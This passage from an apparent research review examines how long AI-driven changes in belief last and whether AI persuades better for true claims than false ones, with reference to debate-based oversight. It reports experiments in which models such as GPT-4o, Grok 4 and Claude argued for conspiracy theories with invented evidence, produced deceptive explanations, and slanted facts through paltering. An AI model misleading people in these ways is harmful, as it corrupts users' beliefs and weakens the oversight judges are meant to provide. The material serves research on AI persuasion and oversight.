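The larger, preregistered experiment therefore did not replicate the clearest result from the smaller one. Costello and Rabb's team also applied the method from the voter study and estimated that 12% of the change in beliefs about Kirk was reflected in beliefs about the church attack. They treat that figure as suggestive, because anything that affected both later ratings but not the first would distort it.

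### Spotting falsehoods without help

Two studies tested the skill of spotting falsehoods more directly. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people attend three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated, and judged which were real. They then discussed these items with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

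Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when people had the AI's help. They changed their answer in 81% of the conversations in which they started out wrong, and they almost never abandoned a correct answer. The test favoured the AI because the researchers had already removed every item it got wrong.

On the new items, which participants judged alone right after using the AI, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Participants recognised real news as well as before but became worse at spotting fabricated items, which accounted for nearly all of the decline.

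That drop could mean that people had come to depend on the AI, but there are other explanations. Everyone in the study used the AI, so there is no comparison group to show the effect of judging headlines for four weeks without it. The unaided items also came at the end of sessions that took about 40 minutes, when participants may have been tired. Accuracy at the start of each session, two weeks after participants last used the AI, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points, with an interval from a 15-point fall to a 2-point rise. The study therefore provides better evidence that people failed to learn than that they got worse.

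The researchers showed people a couple of old items again in the later sessions, which could have revealed how long the individual corrections lasted, but they left those items out of the analysis.

People seemed to learn more from some conversations than others. They did better at the start of sessions if the AI had tended to ask them guiding questions, and worse if it had immediately given them the answer. These are correlations from a small sample, and the researchers checked many features of the conversations, so some would look important by chance.

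A much larger experiment used guiding questions from the outset and still found no lasting skill. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, by Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), examined corrections of false captions on genuine photographs. People in the United States, India and Singapore received links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot, or no correction. The chatbot led its users through five steps, including comparing the picture with the caption and checking the source, before giving its own verdict.

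Right after the session, the chatbot group was better than the control group at telling true claims from false ones, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The links and the written explanation made no detectable difference to accuracy. The researchers retested 2,142 people about a week later, with no help available, and the chatbot group's advantage had gone. Its score had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the control group, at least as much as it had gained.

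Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as a real decline that the chatbot caused. The evidence for that is weak, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time. Their strongest results come from particular ways of dividing the data. In India, the chatbot group declined both on claims it had discussed and on claims it hadn't, while in Singapore the decline was concentrated in claims people had seen before. Still, if the chatbot had taught people a useful routine for checking claims, they should have had some advantage on unfamiliar ones, and the experiment found none.

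### Corrections compared with opinions

The usable figures for corrections are 49% after five to six weeks and 58% after two months. For political opinions, the figures were 33% to 57% after about a month and 14% after five to ten months. If opinion changes keep fading during the second month, the corrections of myths in the Queensland study lasted longer than opinion changes do. But none of the opinion studies took measurements at two months, and the uncertainty range around the 58% covers all the one-month opinion results.

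Rabb and colleagues' antisemitism study also measured how favourably people viewed Jews, so changes in belief and attitude can be compared within one experiment. Among the 266 participants who initially viewed Jews unfavourably, the debunking conversation improved their view by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. At follow-up, 53% of this improvement remained, compared with 49% of the change in conspiracy belief, calculated by the same method. The interval for attitudes is wide, from 39% to 69%, but there is no sign that the change in factual belief lasted better.

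This is still an unusual case. The AI was told to focus on facts about the conspiracy theory, so the change in attitude probably came from the change in belief, and it would make sense for the two to fade together. A simple comparison of the groups at follow-up also showed no significant effect on attitudes, so the 53% relies on the regression method.

Comparisons between different experiments have more serious problems. The correction studies recruited people who strongly believed something false, then tried to correct the belief each person held most firmly. Average belief started at 82 in one study and 91 in the other, so it had a lot of room to fall, and regression to the mean is a large factor. The political experiments assigned people issues on which most had no such extreme view. A ratio of 0.5 may therefore reflect a control group drifting towards the middle in the correction studies,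 but persuaded people returning to their old opinions in the political experiments.

People also keep hearing political arguments after they leave the experiment, but they rarely hear anyone argue that we use only 10% of our brains. Even among factual corrections, how long the effect lasts seems to depend heavily on the subject. Jaidka and colleagues cite fact-checks done without AI that still improved beliefs two weeks later in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They also cite corrections of false beliefs about COVID-19 whose effects disappeared within weeks in the United States, Great Britain and Canada.

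All of these corrections moved people away from claims that the researchers considered false. If the corrections do last longer than changed opinions, the reason could be that they are true, or just that they concern facts, which people may reconsider less often than their politics. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the AI never argued for the false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI can also argue persuasively for false claims.

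## Why do some changed beliefs last and others fade?

Psychologists mostly explain how long a changed belief lasts by how carefully the person thought about the arguments, what they remember later, and what they keep hearing from the people and media around them. Truth itself is not one of these factors, so true conclusions will last longer than false ones only if they more often come with something that preserves beliefs, such as evidence that holds up when people check it.

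### Depth of thought

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, tried to explain why some attitude changes outlast others. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking carefully about the information relevant to an issue and relating it to what one already knows. In their model, people who are both motivated and able to elaborate take the central route, in which arguments persuade them. People who lack either the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on a cue, such as an attractive speaker or the sheer number of arguments.

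One explanation compares changed beliefs to the exam answers of two students. The first student has studied and works out each answer from what they know. The second hasn't, and picks "b" because the last two answers were "c". The first student is more likely to give the same answers later.

The model predicts that changes of mind through the central route last longer, resist later counter-arguments better and are a better guide to behaviour. People who take this route weigh each new argument against what they already believe about the subject, which links the conclusion to their other knowledge and makes it easier to recall. Knowing that they have thought hard may also make them surer of the conclusion. A cue creates fewer of these links, so a change based on one needs constant reminders, such as advertisements and campaign posters.

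The same feature of a message can persuade people by either route. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy a brand. An older smoker who worries about their health may read the reasons and find them convincing. A teenager who doesn't smoke may just notice that there are a lot of them. So counting the claims in a chatbot's messages doesn't show whether anybody weighed them.

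### Which part of a debunking conversation matters?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults who believed such a theory. In the first, an AI argued against each person's theory, and the researchers varied one feature at a time between groups. The table shows how far average belief fell on a 0-to-100 scale.

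| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

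Only the version without facts was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

These figures are raw falls in belief, with no control group for comparison. The second experiment had a control group, which chatted about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. A single message tailored to the person's theory, with no conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points.

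The first experiment could reliably detect only changes that weakened the effect by more than half, so features such as presenting the exchange as a debate may still matter somewhat. Removing "facts" also meant that the AI had to leave out evidence, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of these omissions mattered.

The result fits the idea that people respond to the content of arguments. It doesn't test the prediction about time, because Costello and colleagues measured belief right after the conversation. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, a larger share of the 10.9-point fall than of the 3.8-point fall should last a month. A follow-up of both groups could check this, but it would need a large sample to measure what was left of such a small effect.

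Facts might also persuade as a cue, if people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this cue as one of several possible reasons. The brief conversations in *Just the Facts* are some evidence against it, since they contained a third fewer claims than the standard ones and worked about as well.

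In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People can think hard about a claim even when they can't tell whether it is true.

### Does less arguing back mean faster fading?

Conversations with AI offer a way to test the depth explanation, because people may think less critically in them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI systems' long, rapid messages may have given people less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of objections than the human persuaders' shorter, slower ones did.

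People may also see little point in arguing with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI system wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking with another person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people explained that an AI couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance.

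The follow-up after five to ten months did not find that the effects of AI persuasion faded faster than those of human persuasion. They should have faded faster if people accept AI arguments with less scrutiny.

This is only weak evidence against the depth explanation, because the estimates were too imprecise to show which effect faded faster. Participants also didn't know whether they were talking with a person or a machine, so a reluctance to argue with machines could have affected only those who guessed they were talking with one.

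The comparison also differs from the one Petty and Cacioppo had in mind. Their prediction is about people who receive the same message and change their minds by the same amount, some through careful thought and others through a cue. The AI systems and the human persuaders wrote different messages and changed people's minds by different amounts.

People can think carefully about an argument without objecting to it. In the elaboration likelihood model, someone who agrees with an argument after comparing it with what they know has taken the central route. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and pace, participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The longer messages may have given people more to think about, or their volume may have impressed them. Asking participants to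 write down their thoughts during the conversation would help distinguish these possibilities.

In Corbett and Tangen's study, the AI tutor's estimated lead over the textbook passage shrank so little that there may not be much of a decline to explain. They consider a version of the cue explanation for it. A tutor that answers a person's own confusions in everyday terms makes the correction easy to follow, and people tend to judge claims that are easy to follow as true. That impression could wear off, which would explain why the lead shrank.

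The immigration experiment also fits poorly with the depth explanation. Talking with a chatbot seems to take more thought than watching a three-minute video, yet the effects of both faded at almost exactly the same rate. But nobody measured how much thought either one provoked, and the video's moving story about a student may have made people think too.

### What people remember

A person who rates a claim again after a month can work out an answer from the arguments they remember or recall their earlier conclusion. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, careful thought makes both the supporting information and the attitude itself easier to retrieve. Someone could therefore forget every argument but keep the conclusion. They would give the same rating as a person who remembered everything, but would have less to say if challenged.

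In the follow-ups by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Corbett and Tangen, people rated the claims again but weren't asked to recall the arguments, so the results can't show how often people still remembered the reasons for a belief that had lasted.

Selective memory can also undo a change of mind. If people tend to remember the arguments for their own side, or only the weak ones for the other side, reconsidering the question may lead them back to their original view.

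People can also forget where a message came from. During the Second World War, researchers measured how an army propaganda film affected American soldiers' opinions, and found a larger effect nine weeks after the screening than five days after it. They proposed that people at first discount a message from a source they distrust, but later remember the message without connecting it to the source, so it becomes more persuasive. This delayed gain is called the sleeper effect.

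*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes the sleeper effect as notoriously hard to produce. Across a long series of experiments, the researchers found it mostly when people read the message before learning that it was unreliable. When the warning came first, the effect generally did not appear. They proposed that the message and the warning have opposite effects on belief, and that the warning's effect fades sooner.

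*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. When people had a reason to trust the message, its persuasive effect fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations over time. When they had a reason to distrust it, the effect rose by 0.08. In most cases, then, a distrusted message keeps about the same effect, while a trusted one loses some.

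The rise was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message. It was also larger when the arguments and the warning both had a strong effect at first, and when the warning came after the arguments. So thinking carefully about an argument can help its effect last longer than the effect of a good reason to reject it.

One of the early experiments in the collection suggests that people may still know the source was unreliable but fail to connect it with the message. When researchers didn't remind people of the distrusted source, its persuasive effect rose slightly over time, by 0.11 standard deviations. When they reminded people just before the later survey, the effect fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but both are in the direction this explanation predicts.

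If forgetting is the problem, reminders should help. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* covers experiments on messages that prepare people for a misleading claim. In one experiment, people read such a message and then, either immediately or about 10 or 30 days later, saw a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about global warming. Some reread the message after 10 days. As the title indicates, boosters aimed at memory made the protection last longer.

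### What people keep hearing

After an experiment, participants go back to the friends, news and habits that gave them their old belief. They may have heard the AI's case once, while the people around them keep repeating the other side. Repetition alone makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The Trajectory of Truth* sets out competing predictions about how this effect changes over time. It should weaken if it depends on the statement feeling familiar or easy to process, but grow if people forget where they heard the statement and credit it to a better source.

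On this explanation, a change of mind should fade fastest when the old belief is common among the people around someone. Corbett and Tangen cite surveys in which more than 90% of teachers believed that students learn best when lessons match their "learning styles". If an AI tutor talks a teacher out of this idea, the teacher will hear it again from colleagues. A new view should be easier to keep when nobody around the person discusses the question.

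There is some evidence for this pull towards old views. According to *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, warnings about fake news help briefly, but partisan bias then returns. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people's convictions stayed partly anchored to their initial opinions even after repeated exposure to AI arguments. Neither paper shows that other people cause this pull, which could also come from a person's own memory and habits.

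*Just the Facts* included a measure that could help separate these causes. Participants in the second experiment rated how many people close to them had said they agreed with the conspiracy theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group, and Costello and colleagues found no clear sign that such agreement weakened the effect. But the experiment measured this effect before participants had gone back to those friends and relatives. If friends and relatives bring old beliefs back, the participants who reported the most agreement should have lost more of the change a month later.

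### What follows for true and false conclusions

The debate about supersonic airliners shows how each explanation could favour either the true conclusion or the false one.

| Explanation | The true conclusion lasts better if | The false conclusion lasts better if |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of thought | the judge weighed the evidence about Concorde and the ban | the judge worked through a plausible case that the aircraft were unreliable |
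| Memory | the judge remembers that Concorde was in commercial service | a vivid but misleading detail is easier to remember, or the judge forgets why they distrusted it |
| Surroundings | the judge later sees a documentary about Concorde | the judge's friends keep saying that supersonic travel was a failure |

Deeper thought is the most promising route to a positive retention gap. Petty and Cacioppo expect careful, impartial thought to make the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones easier to see, provided people know enough to judge them. They also expect people to be more impartial when they don't mind which answer is right, such as a couple comparing mortgages from several banks. A judge with no stake in the question is in a similar position.

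This would mainly produce a truth advantage, since careful judges would reject more of the false arguments straight away. But it could also affect how long the average conclusion lasts. Suppose 100 judges hear a case for a true claim and another 100 hear a case for a false one. Half of each group think carefully and half skim. The true case convinces 40 of the 50 careful judges and the false case convinces only 10, while each case convinces 25 of the 50 skimmers. A month later, 60% of the convinced careful judges still hold their new belief, compared with 20% of the convinced skimmers.

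Of the 65 judges convinced by the true case, 29 still believe it, or about 45%. Of the 35 convinced by the false case, 11 still believe it, or about 31%. The true conclusion has lasted better on average because a larger share of the judges convinced by the false case were skimmers. A careful judge who accepted the false conclusion would hold on to it just as firmly as one who accepted the true conclusion.

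That depends on careful judges being able to spot the flaws. If the false case had also convinced 40 of them, 45% would have kept their new belief on both sides and the gap would have disappeared. The participants in the 2026 study may have been closer to this, since they mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, although they had no opposing debater to point out errors. Enjoying hard thinking doesn't necessarily protect people either. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, people who enjoy it were among those the AI persuaded more easily, even though about one in six of its turns relied on fallacious reasoning.

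The sleeper effect also works regardless of whether a claim is true. A judge who rejected a lie because they caught the debater inventing a source might find the lie more convincing once they forget the invention. Someone who distrusts AI might likewise come to accept a correct argument they had dismissed, once they forget that it came from an AI.

Later confirmation could favour the truth more reliably, but only on subjects that come up again. For example, a judge who has read about Concorde may well see one in a museum. But judges who rule on an obscure step in a mathematical proof will probably never hear about it again, so later experience won't help them keep a correct conclusion or drop a mistaken one.

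## Is AI better at arguing for truths than for falsehoods?

When people are unsure about a claim, AI is mostly no better at arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, and can move them about as far in either direction. Truth has an advantage mainly among people who are already confident in the right answer, who need the least help. Researchers measured these effects right after the conversation, so the results give the starting size, *D*(0), before any decay.

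### The same AI for and against a conspiracy theory

The most direct comparison comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. The July 2026 version of their paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. After a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes, participants rated the theory again. Those who had heard the case for it received a correction before they left.

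Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. Study 2 used GPT-4o with its usual safeguards and again found no detectable advantage for arguing the truth.

None of the four experiments had a control group, so the comparison assumes that ratings would have stayed the same without any persuasion. If they would have drifted down by 1.4 points anyway, as ratings did in the control group of *Just the Facts*, the AI's real effects in Study 1 would be 15.1 points upwards and 10.7 downwards, putting the false side further ahead. An upward drift of the same size would put the true side slightly ahead. The effects are roughly equal either way, but the true side could easily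 have a small advantage that this comparison misses.

Some of the "true" and "false" labels are also uncertain. Participants chose their own theories, which ranged from a faked Moon landing to a laboratory origin for COVID-19. The origin of COVID-19 is still unsettled, so an AI that argued against a laboratory origin may have been wrong.

Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, a difference that the averages don't show. In Study 1, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people the AI argued out of a theory, but in only 8% of those it argued into one. The other experiments showed the same pattern. A fall of 40 points takes an undecided person from 50 to 10, which is close to rejecting the theory. Arguing for the truth may therefore produce firm conclusions more often, even where it doesn't move belief further on average.

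### What instructions and safeguards change

In Study 3, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained as persuasive as before, but its arguments for them became much less persuasive. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI did not really try. It often argued against the theory once it began setting out the facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where it did argue for the theory, it achieved 64% of the standard model's effect. That figure compares people from two separate experiments, so it is less reliable than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

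Study 4 tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Three of them did as they were told.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall when arguing against it (points) | Share of claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

Claude made the fewest false claims of the three models and raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, but an AI can evidently promote a conspiracy theory without filling a conversation with false claims.

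The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it was supposed to. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. This is a very large truth advantage, but it comes from the model's behaviour and doesn't show whether people can detect a bad argument. An oversight scheme can't rely on this advantage if training rewards a debater for winning whichever side it is assigned.

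Study 4 also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The AI changed these answers much more when it argued for the truth. After it argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour dropped by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points, and the rise could be due to chance. People apparently became more inclined to believe a theory without wanting to vouch for it in public. Nobody published anything, so these are stated intentions. A judge's recorded verdict might resemble either a private rating or a public post, and no experiment has compared the three.

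### A quiz with honest and dishonest advisers

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and the participants gained nothing by being right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) changed both conditions in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people to answer ten two-choice questions correctly: trivia, questions built around common illusions, and forecasts. Some people worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for every answer they swayed. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracies.

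The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column averages the results for honest and dishonest persuasion.

| Persuader | No persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| Paid humans | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |

Claude helped more than the human persuaders did when it was honest, and did more damage than they did when it was dishonest. Its effect was slightly larger when it was dishonest (15.1 points) than when it was honest (12.2 points), but the difference is well within sampling error.

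Another measure is how often participants chose Claude's answer, which they did 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates how much more persuasive Claude is when it argues for the truth. About 70% of answers would have been right without any help, so the 89% includes many that participants already knew.

The comparison also depends on how many answers each kind of persuasion could change. Working alone, people got about 30% of answers wrong, and honest persuasion reduced that by 12 percentage points, or about two fifths. Dishonest persuasion reduced the 70% they got right by 15 points, or about a fifth. By this measure, honest persuasion was more effective. But the comparison is imperfect, because the answers people get right alone include many they know well, and beliefs held that firmly are hard to change whether or not they are true.

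The last column of the table is directly relevant to oversight because this quiz closely resembles consultancy. On average, quiz takers advised by Claude did no better than people with no help, and those advised by DeepSeek did worse.

Participants got better at resisting false advice as the quiz went on. With each question, the share who accepted Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while acceptance of its right answers didn't detectably change. The same happened with DeepSeek but not with human persuaders. Liu and colleagues think that people who noticed the AI's errors began to discount its advice. That would give true answers a growing advantage over a session, provided people know enough to notice the errors.

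Models vary in how well they mislead people. *Gemma 2* (2024), a technical report on a family of smaller open models from Google, describes a similar test with 100 participants, in which the model was clearly worse than humans at persuading people of wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at misleading people than humans who were paid to succeed.

### Confidence makes the difference

The best evidence that AI is more persuasive when it is right comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The paper is mostly about how people respond to repeated advice, but it also pools 677 conversations in which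 an AI disagreed with the participant, who couldn't tell from its track record whether it was right. The AI persuaded participants in 81% of the conversations where it was right and 71% of those where it was wrong.

Nearly all of that gap came from confident people. According to Jones and colleagues' statistical model, among people who were 50% confident, an AI would persuade 83% of those who were wrong and 82% of those who were right. Among people who were 90% confident, it would persuade 77% of those who were wrong but only 60% of those who were right. The advantage of arguing for the truth grows from about 1 percentage point to 17.

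A likely reason is that people who are confidently right often know why, and can check the AI's argument against what they know. Confidence alone is a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The analysis was exploratory, not preregistered, but it does explain why people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory showed no advantage for truth on average. This is bad news for oversight, because developers most need help with questions the judge can't answer alone, and the judge should be unsure about those.

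AI's advantage in arguing for truths seems to depend on discussion. In one experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer. When a hint contradicted their own answer, they accepted it 25% of the time if it was true and 32% if it was false, so true answers were evidently not more believable in themselves. For full conversations without feedback, the rates were 81% and 48%.

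One question shows how discussion can expose a falsehood. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days. On which day is it half its final size? The answer is day 9, but some AI advisers had to argue for day 5. They conceded in 54% of those conversations, presumably because simple doubling shows that day 5 is wrong. Across all the questions, AI advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, and in one of the 1,467 where they defended the truth.

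Newer models may not concede like this. GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. On the final question, it succeeded 78% of the time with truths and 63% with falsehoods, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with truths and 33% with falsehoods. The gap looks larger for humans, but the experiment was too small to establish that it is.

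In an experiment with 1,192 participants, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that an AI's deceptive explanations persuaded people more than its honest ones did. The participants read these explanations, whereas people in a conversation can ask questions and push back.

An AI may also argue better for what it believes than for what it doesn't. Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer in their experiments was also the answer the AI would have given if asked neutrally. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of belief using 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion with no agreed answer. The researchers first recorded which side each of four models consistently took, then had the models argue both sides before a weaker AI judge. The models won more often when they defended their own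 view, although another AI system rated their arguments for the opposite view as better written. If the same holds for human judges and factual questions, some of the advantage of arguing for the truth comes from the model believing it, and that part would work against the truth whenever the model is mistaken.

### Misleading people with true facts

So far "true" and "false" have described the conclusion an AI argues for, but an AI can support a false conclusion with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies this in human negotiation and defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. It differs from lying, which uses false statements, and from omission, which is passive.

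For example, a debater might say that American research never produced a supersonic airliner fit for service. Even if this is true, the judge may conclude that the government had nothing to ban, because the debater hasn't mentioned that Concorde was flying.

In the first three studies by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, most of the claims that AI systems made in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3. Telling an AI to state only facts therefore weakens its case for a false conclusion but doesn't eliminate it.

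AI systems can slant the facts without being told to. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave twelve model set-ups the same six facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Three facts favoured it and three counted against it. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an organisation that wanted, for example, more people to sign up. When writing for the organisation, the models rarely dropped the unfavourable facts, but they tended to put the favourable ones earlier and soften the rest, for instance by calling a cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

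The researchers scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the organisation's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. For most models, the average score rose by about 0.2 when they had a goal, which is equivalent to one neutral description in five becoming favourable. The experiment had no human readers, so it measured slant in the text, not how far the text would change anyone's mind.

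On some subjects, true facts are not enough to mislead. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers defending a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations. Across all 3,563 conversations, including those with human advisers, only 1.4% contained misleading statements but no false ones. This may be because a physics or probability puzzle offers far fewer suggestive facts to select from than a presidential assassination does. However, the human coders agreed with each other less about what was misleading than about any other feature they looked for.

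The truth advantage is harder to interpret because a fact-checker can approve every sentence of an argument and still miss that its conclusion is false. A true conclusion can also rest on a bad argument. One human adviser in the Jones experiments supported a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A listener who later learns Everest's real height may abandon the correct answer.

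### Why these experiments don't test debate

Debate rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In all the human experiments above, no one else refuted the AI's arguments, so participants had to find the flaws alone, during a short conversation, usually on a subject they knew little about.

Irving and colleagues express the difference in logical notation. Let *H* be the judge's decision on a question *q*, where *x* is what a persuader says. A lone persuader succeeds if

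∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

which means that some argument *x* exists that makes the judge accept. In a debate with one reply, the persuader needs

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which means that some argument *x* still convinces the judge after every possible reply *y*. The second condition is much harder to meet. A misleading selection of facts may satisfy the first condition and fail the second as soon as an opponent mentions Concorde.

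Suppose an AI arguing alone convinces 60 out of 100 judges, whether its answer is true or false, so the truth has no advantage. If an opponent can win back 40 of the 60 judges who believed the false answer, but only 10 of the 60 who believed the true one, 20 judges still believe the false answer and 50 still believe the true one. Debate would then work well. If the opponent wins back 30 in each case, debate gives the truth no advantage. The results without an opponent are the same in both scenarios, so we can't use them to determine which is closer to reality.

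Even if one-sided AI arguments were much more persuasive for truths than for falsehoods, honest debaters might not have the same advantage in a debate. A dishonest debater also gets to reply, and might be as good at casting doubt on a sound argument as an honest one is at exposing a lie.

In one-sided experiments, unsure people follow honest and dishonest persuaders about equally, so any gain in accuracy from debate has to come almost entirely from what the opponent adds. If honest persuaders had been far more convincing, consultancy, which has no opponent, might have been good enough.

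## Do false beliefs produced by AI fade faster than true ones?

Nobody knows yet, because no published experiment appears to have had AI systems argue people into both true and false beliefs and then questioned them again days or weeks later. The closest evidence comes from one small experiment on false memories and from research that did not involve AI on how people remember facts and corrections. This evidence does not show that true beliefs last longer, and part of it gives a reason to expect that false ones do.

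The longer follow-ups of AI persuasion on factual questions, such as Corbett and Tangen's study of psychology myths, cover only the true side.

### Debriefing ends the measurement

The main obstacle is ethical, because researchers who deliberately mislead people are expected to correct the falsehoods, and they usually do so before the participants leave. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues debriefed people in two steps. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation, including the first AI's instructions, and rebutted each false claim. Afterwards, participants rated the theory a third time.

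In Study 1, the AI raised belief by almost 14 points, and the debriefing then lowered it by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it started. In Study 2, the debriefing lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with the AI, then fell to 10% after the correction.

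So people will give up a new false belief if someone tells them, within minutes, that an AI misled them and explains how. This doesn't show whether the belief would have faded on its own. A belief can be easy to correct and still last a long time. Someone who has a friend's birthday wrong by a day will accept the right date at once, but may keep the wrong one for years if nobody corrects it.

The debriefing may not have fully undone the effect of the false arguments either. In Study 1, people who had heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than those whom an AI had misled and then corrected. In Study 2, the difference was nearly 10 points. But the correcting AI only had to rebut particular false claims, while the debunking AI had to make the whole case against the theory. That could explain the difference even if the false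 arguments had no lasting effect.

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues gave the corrective conversation to everyone, including the people an AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory. It again reversed the new belief in conspiracies, but it preserved the effect of the debunking. The AI systems had been free to invent evidence on both sides, so some people had presumably reached a true conclusion partly through false claims, and they kept it after a fact-check. This advantage for true conclusions depends on someone checking the arguments, and Costello and colleagues observed it within a single session.

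### False memories of a robbery

One experiment left AI-induced falsehoods in place for a week. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. After a short break playing Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video. Five of the questions contained a false detail. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

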